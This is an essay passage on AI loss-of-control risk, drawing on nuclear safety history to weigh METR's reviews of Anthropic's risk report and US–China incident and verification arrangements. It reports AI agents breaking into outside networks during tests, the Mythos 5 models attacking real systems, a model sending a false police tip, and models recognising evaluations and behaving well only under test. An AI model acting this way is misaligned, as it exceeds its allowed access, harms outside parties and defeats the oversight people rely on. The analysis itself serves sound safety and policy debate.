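Anthropic claimed in its *Risk Report* that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld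 from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company had the right to redact their review or veto its publication, though it did neither.

METR then got much more access to study a related danger, that AI might speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

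METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate concern in a race, but it leaves readers unable to check much of the reasoning, so they have to trust METR's conclusions. Reviewers of nuclear weapons also worked in secret, but the state owned the weapons and the test data, so officials with clearance could see everything the reviewers had seen.

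METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that a later exercise at OpenAI found several new vulnerabilities.

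In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that these arrangements are no substitute for real oversight. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants.

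The October review's blunt criticism is some evidence against the charge of dependence. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because even in the nuclear case, frank criticism did not guarantee action, as Sandia's long struggle over its older bombs showed.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that a more basic problem is the vagueness of companies' claims about loss of control, which no one can verify or disprove because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. A reviewer asked only to check those claims may therefore learn little. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, would rather have outside investigators gather new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, which would also let other scientists judge how good the investigation was.

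### Years without a catastrophe

Thirty years without an accidental nuclear explosion ruled out only an annual risk above roughly 10%. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe by escaping human control. But if developers have been using potentially dangerous AI agents for two years, the same calculation rules out only an annual risk above about 78%.

Even that may claim too much. If METR is right that the models of July 2026 were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the record up to then shows very little about what would happen with models that could. Fred Iklé faced the same difficulty in 1958, when most of the reassuring record came from bombs whose crews kept the nuclear core separate. An AI model too weak to cause a catastrophe is like a bomb without its core, and developers are trying to make their models more capable.

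### Tests, time and theory

An AI model can respond to signs that it is being tested, whereas a warhead component cannot. When Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions in its reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, they did so only after stating that the setting was simulated. They were right, so the results do not show whether they would have stopped on a real network. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes. Millions of test runs without harmful actions would be much weaker evidence if the models behaved well because they had recognized the test.

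Risk estimates also go out of date faster for AI than they did for weapons. Some warheads stayed in service for decades, so engineers could use an estimate for years. Anthropic's report covered its models as of 15 July 2026, and when METR's review appeared 97 days later, Anthropic already had newer ones. METR (2026) considers regular reviews of a whole company much more promising than reviews of one model at the time of its release. But a company can also withdraw or retrain a dangerous model far more quickly than the armed services could refit thousands of bombs.

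The lack of an accepted theory may be the hardest of these differences to overcome. When Teller and his colleagues asked whether a bomb could ignite the air, they could put the most dangerous values they thought possible into their equations. Sandia's engineers could test their safety switches directly. There is no agreed equation for loss of control of AI, so there is no obvious way to calculate a worst case.

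Some researchers have tried to estimate the risk of losing control of AI. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels, Max Tegmark and two colleagues, used games in which weaker AI systems supervised stronger ones to estimate how often supervision would fail. Tegmark wants companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control, named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly set a limit for the risk of igniting the atmosphere. Tegmark has put this probability at about 90% for highly advanced AI. But nobody knows how well results from such games carry over to real systems, so the calculation is much less secure than the 1946 calculation of the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

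In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster could justify a probability by pointing to similar past events or to a tested theory, but that neither exists for human extinction by AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and expressing it as a number can make it look more precise than it is. This is a strong argument against relying on any single estimate, including a very low one.

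### Is loss of control the main danger?

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that loss of control should dominate the discussion. *Prospect* contrasts their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with the fears of the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who believes that current AI systems sometimes knowingly lie to their users. The paper argues that dangerous systems would usually fail at less important jobs first, giving organizations reason not to trust them with more important ones.

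Kapoor and Narayanan updated this view with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what the models can do. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but don't assume it would lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They urge reform of institutions, and think the most neglected defence is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

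The incidents of 2026 fit this view fairly well. A testing partner misconfigured a network, instructions did not mention forms, and nobody read the logs for two months. These are organizational failures with familiar remedies. Anthropic also found that in the four hacking incidents its models pursued only their assigned task, did not work together, and did not try to hide what they did.

Researchers who worry more about loss of control can point to the same cases. Mythos 5 kept attacking real systems despite considerable evidence that they were real, and the audits before its release gave no warning of this. The argument that dangerous systems will fail at small jobs first also depends on organizations noticing the failures and acting on them before they give AI more important work. The Philadelphia case is a small example of how slowly a company can notice a failure.

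Some future evidence would help decide between the two views. If models remained much weaker at open-ended work while their scores on checkable tasks kept rising, AI would look less likely to take over AI research rapidly, which would support Kapoor and his colleagues. Their view would also gain support if serious incidents became rarer as developers improved their instructions, networks and monitoring, even while using more capable models more widely. If models began to pursue goals beyond their tasks, or to hide their actions from developers who were watching closely, better management would look much less adequate.

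Analysts could also compare how much authority organizations give AI systems with how reliable those systems have proved in lesser roles. Kapoor and his colleagues would have a weaker case if competition led companies to hand important decisions to AI before they had evidence of that reliability.

The fall from about 80% to about 30% in Anthropic's test fits both views. It may mean that training is correcting an ordinary fault, or only that newer models behave better in that particular test. A similar fall in the rate of incidents outside tests, across runs with comparable access and tasks, would be better evidence that the fault was going away.

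## Which agreements between nuclear rivals could be repeated for AI?

Two governments can agree to warn each other of a danger without agreeing on how likely it is. American and Soviet officials never agreed on the odds of an accidental missile launch, but in 1971 they promised to tell each other about one immediately. The United States and China have begun to discuss similar arrangements for AI, but so far they have agreed on very little that either could verify.

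### Agreements up to December 2026

President Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported in September that officials had held a first dialogue while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. (Biden administration officials had met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in 2024, but no second round followed.)

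During Xi's visit to Washington that September, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November", while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue" and expected the meeting "in November". The different names probably don't matter, since SI is Trump's preferred name for AI. A bigger problem is that neither quoted passage defines an incident. China's list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), adds that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

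The accounts of the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, differ more. Trump said the two leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In China's account, AI should be "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, had already used that phrase for Xi's position in September, so its use in November is weak evidence of a new commitment.

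Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that month that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. In November 2024, both governments made a narrower promise that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they put it in their written accounts of a summit, so it did not depend on one official's recollection.

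The leaders of six other countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) signed the Paris Call on 9 November, together with the heads of ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Others may still join, according to the Turkish news agency report that lists the signers, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* ("Some countries and technology companies signed a declaration on AI safety"). In the official text, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signers accept that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone.

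The companies that signed the Paris Call promised mechanisms for shutting down their AI systems, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. But the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement is too weak.

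Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). He can propose such a framework but cannot make any government accept it.

### Who would report an AI incident?

A US–China channel might be most useful for explaining that an attack came from an AI agent nobody had ordered to attack. American developers' agents broke into outside computers during tests in 2026. If one broke into a Chinese power company's computers, officials in Beijing could easily mistake it for a deliberate American cyberattack. President Johnson used the Moscow hotline similarly in 1967 to explain why American aircraft were heading towards a damaged ship.

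Beijing might not believe the message, because a government could blame a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers could check a suspicious display against independent sensors. Chinese officials could check the American message in a similar way if it included the times of the break-in and the network addresses the agent used. American officials might hesitate to send those details, which could reveal gaps in a company's monitoring.

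In the Cold War, governments owned the missiles and the warning systems, so they learned of problems directly. With AI, a company usually learns first, which makes civilian nuclear power a closer precedent. American reactor operators must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour of declaring an emergency, and the commission keeps its own inspectors at every plant.

Accident reporting has an international precedent too. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until after Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. That September the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention that requires governments to notify countries that an accident's radiation might reach, and to report details including the accident's time, place and nature.

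AI has few such rules. California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, gave large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. The deadline runs from the discovery of the incident, so it would not help when nobody has read the logs. A state office would also have to pass the report to the federal officials who run the channel with China. The whole chain has to satisfy a version of the test that Kissinger's Verification Panel applied to cheating:

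time for the company to notice + time to tell its government + time to tell the rival < time before serious harm

Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police, and another nine to tell them. This did little damage, but an agent spreading through another country's networks could do much more in 81 days.

Reporting rules could shorten the later steps, but only better monitoring would shorten the first. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet, including the risk of lawsuits and of helping competitors. A government that wanted prompt reports would probably need to penalize delay and give some protection to companies that report early.

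Even a prompt report is useless if the other government doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US Defense Secretary. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the United States and China need a habit of talking before an emergency. Washington and Moscow formed that habit by exchanging routine notices of missile tests through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. A similar channel for AI could carry notices of large cybersecurity exercises whose AI agents might stray outside the exercise.

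### Which safety methods could a developer give away?

American officials told the Soviet Union what the coded locks on their nuclear weapons did, but kept the designs secret. The locks also didn't make the weapons more powerful. Many AI safety methods are harder to separate from methods that make AI more capable.

The best-known example is training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed the technique partly to make AI follow human intentions. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from a model more than 100 times its size without this training. The technique also helped turn language models into commercial products, so a company that shared it with a rival would have given away much of what made ChatGPT useful.

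Other methods would give a rival much less. The ratings below are rough judgements, and the details of each method could change them.

| Method | What it prevents | What else a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for isolating test networks and reading logs | Agents that escape a test unnoticed | Very little |
| Descriptions of past failures | Repeats of the same mistake | Some clues to what unreleased models can do |
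| Tests for dangerous abilities | Release of a model that could help make weapons | Possibly a guide to building those abilities |
| Training that makes models follow instructions | Models that act against their users' intentions | More useful models |

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, reached the compatible conclusion that research on verification and shared protocols might suit cooperation between rivals better than some other kinds of safety work.

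A method need not be useless to the rival to be worth sharing. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a race, that a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and loss of control −4. The chance of loss of control is 10%, and each country wins half of the safe outcomes. Each can then expect

0.90 × 0.50 − 0.10 × 4 = 0.05

One country now gives the other a method that lowers the chance of loss of control to 8%. The first country still gains if it keeps more than about 40% of the safe outcomes, because 0.92 × 0.40 − 0.08 × 4 is also about 0.05. It could therefore let its rival's share rise from 50% to almost 60%. If loss of control counted as only −1, the rival's share could rise to no more than about 53%. So a government that worries more about losing the race than about losing control has good reason to share little.

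Sharing safety methods could also be dangerous, because a rival with better methods may feel able to build more powerful AI sooner. Sharing them would then lower the risk from each system but not necessarily the total risk.

### Counting silos and counting chips

Satellites made the first limits on nuclear weapons possible because a missile silo is large, takes a long time to build and has only one use. A large AI data centre is also visible from space, but it can switch from serving ordinary customers to training a forbidden model within hours, without any change outside the building.

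Satellites could not count warheads, and chips would also be hard to count because they are small and easy to move. Chinese companies also rent many of their chips abroad. But very few factories can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record each one when it leaves the factory and check later that it is where its owner says.

The training run is the activity that matters most and the hardest to observe. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check it in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a coded fingerprint of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of how it had trained the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and repeat small parts of the training to see whether the record was accurate.

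Inspectors would not need to examine every chip:

chance of catching a hidden run = 1 − (1 − share of chips it used)^(chips inspected)

If a hidden run used 1% of the registered chips, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one chip used in the run. But that calculation covers only chips the inspectors know about. American intelligence similarly missed the SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe because nobody had declared them. The fingerprints would also have to resist tampering by a government that had held the chips for years.

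Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think this kind of verification will fail. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look alike and it is used throughout the economy. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but one who examined a leading AI model might learn about its military uses and its owner's most valuable trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants.

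Nuclear inspectors found a way around a similar problem under the START treaties. The host country covered a missile's warheads so that visiting inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Shavit's fingerprints would serve the same purpose. Mauricio Baker concluded in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that, with enough preparation, checking large-scale AI development could become no harder than the problems nuclear negotiators had managed. That preparation includes developing secure inspection methods, which do not yet work well enough for rivals to rely on them. Vaynman and Volpe are probably right about a treaty that depended on today's methods, but Baker's argument is a reason to start improving those methods now.

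A limit on computing could become outdated even if inspectors enforced it reliably. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a developer could do eight times as much within the same limit after three years. Negotiators made a related mistake in 1972, when they froze the number of launchers but let each side add warheads.

### A cartel instead of a treaty

Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Members might run military systems on separate hardware and isolated networks, or build a marker into them that inspectors could recognize. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as better prices from governments, access to restricted markets and help with the cost of compliance.

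One precedent is the separation of long-range missiles from space launchers. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed both in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put their missiles in hardened silos at remote sites, while space launchers still stood above ground. They did this so the missiles could survive an attack, but it also made missiles easier to distinguish from space launchers.

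This would help governments that wanted to limit AI in weapons. It would do less about loss of control, which could start with a civilian model with no military marker. To address that danger, the cartel would need rules for all highly capable models, and enforcing them would bring back the problem of inspection. The proposal also relies on members not disguising military systems as civilian ones, although that disguise is what makes AI hard to control.

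### Riding out the transition

A country can take some precautions alone. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disable and prepare defences against new weapons that rivals develop with AI. The strategy is meant to help the country avoid disaster however the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes, not to win the race or slow it down. It is inspired by the developments that made the nuclear rivalry more stable.

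*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned critique, describes plans for an intelligence centre to watch rivals' AI and an agency to respond quickly to new threats. Frelinger and Mueller also reject large preventive attacks on AI projects, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage to keep rivals in check.

Albert Wohlstetter's 1958 reasoning about bombers shows why spreading an AI project across several sites could make it safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has an 80% chance of destroying each site it attacks. It will probably stop a project that has one site. If the project can continue at any of ten sites, the chance of destroying all ten is about 11%, assuming that the attacks succeed or fail independently. The rival then has less reason to attack, and the owner has less reason to rush or to attack first. However, the owner would need duplicate equipment,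 and the work would be slower.

Wohlstetter also warned that dispersal alone was poor value when a cheap missile could destroy an expensive squadron. Data centres have a similar problem, since a large one can cost tens of billions of dollars and a cruise missile costs a few million. But Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another RAND proposal, that neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

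The comparison with a second-strike force is incomplete, because a surviving data centre cannot fire back. Any retaliation would have to come from the armed forces, which might struggle to identify who was behind a quiet cyberattack. Karl Mueller, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that a country cannot both protect its AI fully and leave it exposed to reassure a rival. Protection has another drawback if the project itself goes wrong, because a rival could no longer stop it.

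Mazarr would add a public promise by each country not to attack the other's AI projects, along with better intelligence and continued investment. His plan centres on making society able to withstand harm from AI, through stronger computer security, protected infrastructure and practice at working when systems fail. These measures would help whether an attack came from China, a terrorist or an American company's own runaway agent. Fallout shelters, which Congress never fully funded, were similarly useful whatever the source of an attack. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management belong at the core of a competitive AI strategy, which is a reason to fund such measures this time.

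The unsigned critique makes two further objections to Rideout. Chinese leaders might take American fortifications as preparation for a sudden bid for dominance. And if AI began to improve itself quickly, a country that had survived might still fall too far behind to recover. Resilience does not answer the second objection, so Rideout suits a gradual transition better than an abrupt one. Mueller suggests another unilateral step that costs almost nothing, which is for the leading country to avoid exaggerating AGI's military benefits. The American government would find that hard because companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

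### Where the nuclear comparison is weakest

Most of the agreements that reduced the danger of nuclear war had only two parties, whereas AI has many developers, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading models. Washington and Moscow faced a smaller version of this problem when other countries sought the bomb, and they responded by working together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, they also joined other suppliers in restricting nuclear exports. Similar restrictions could work for advanced chips, which few companies make, but they would provide no way to recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

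Private ownership is a smaller obstacle to agreements on AI than it seems, because governments already license and inspect privately owned nuclear reactors and punish operators who hide accidents. But the American government had about twelve years' experience running its own nuclear programme before it let companies own reactors in 1954, whereas AI companies already know more about their systems than any regulator does.

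The speed of change in AI is harder to deal with. The Incidents at Sea Agreement lasted partly because the two navies met every year to review what had gone wrong, and an AI agreement could schedule reviews much more often. Regular reviews work better for rules of conduct than for numerical limits, which governments may take years to renegotiate.

AI also has enormous civilian benefits, so a ban would sacrifice far more than a limit on missiles. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear power if they accepted inspections. It is a useful model, but the plutonium for India's 1974 test came from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks civilian and military uses are much harder to separate in AI-assisted biology than they were in nuclear technology, because open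 scientific access is so valuable and forbidden work is so hard to spot.

The nuclear record best answers the objection that rivals trust each other too little to reach agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline, the rules for ships and the limits on missile defence while they were still enemies. Each could see for itself whether the other was complying, or lost little if it was not. For AI, an incident channel, shared rules for containing tests and stronger defences at home meet the same condition. A limit on training runs does not meet it yet, and neither does a spoken promise, described by only one government, about military decisions.
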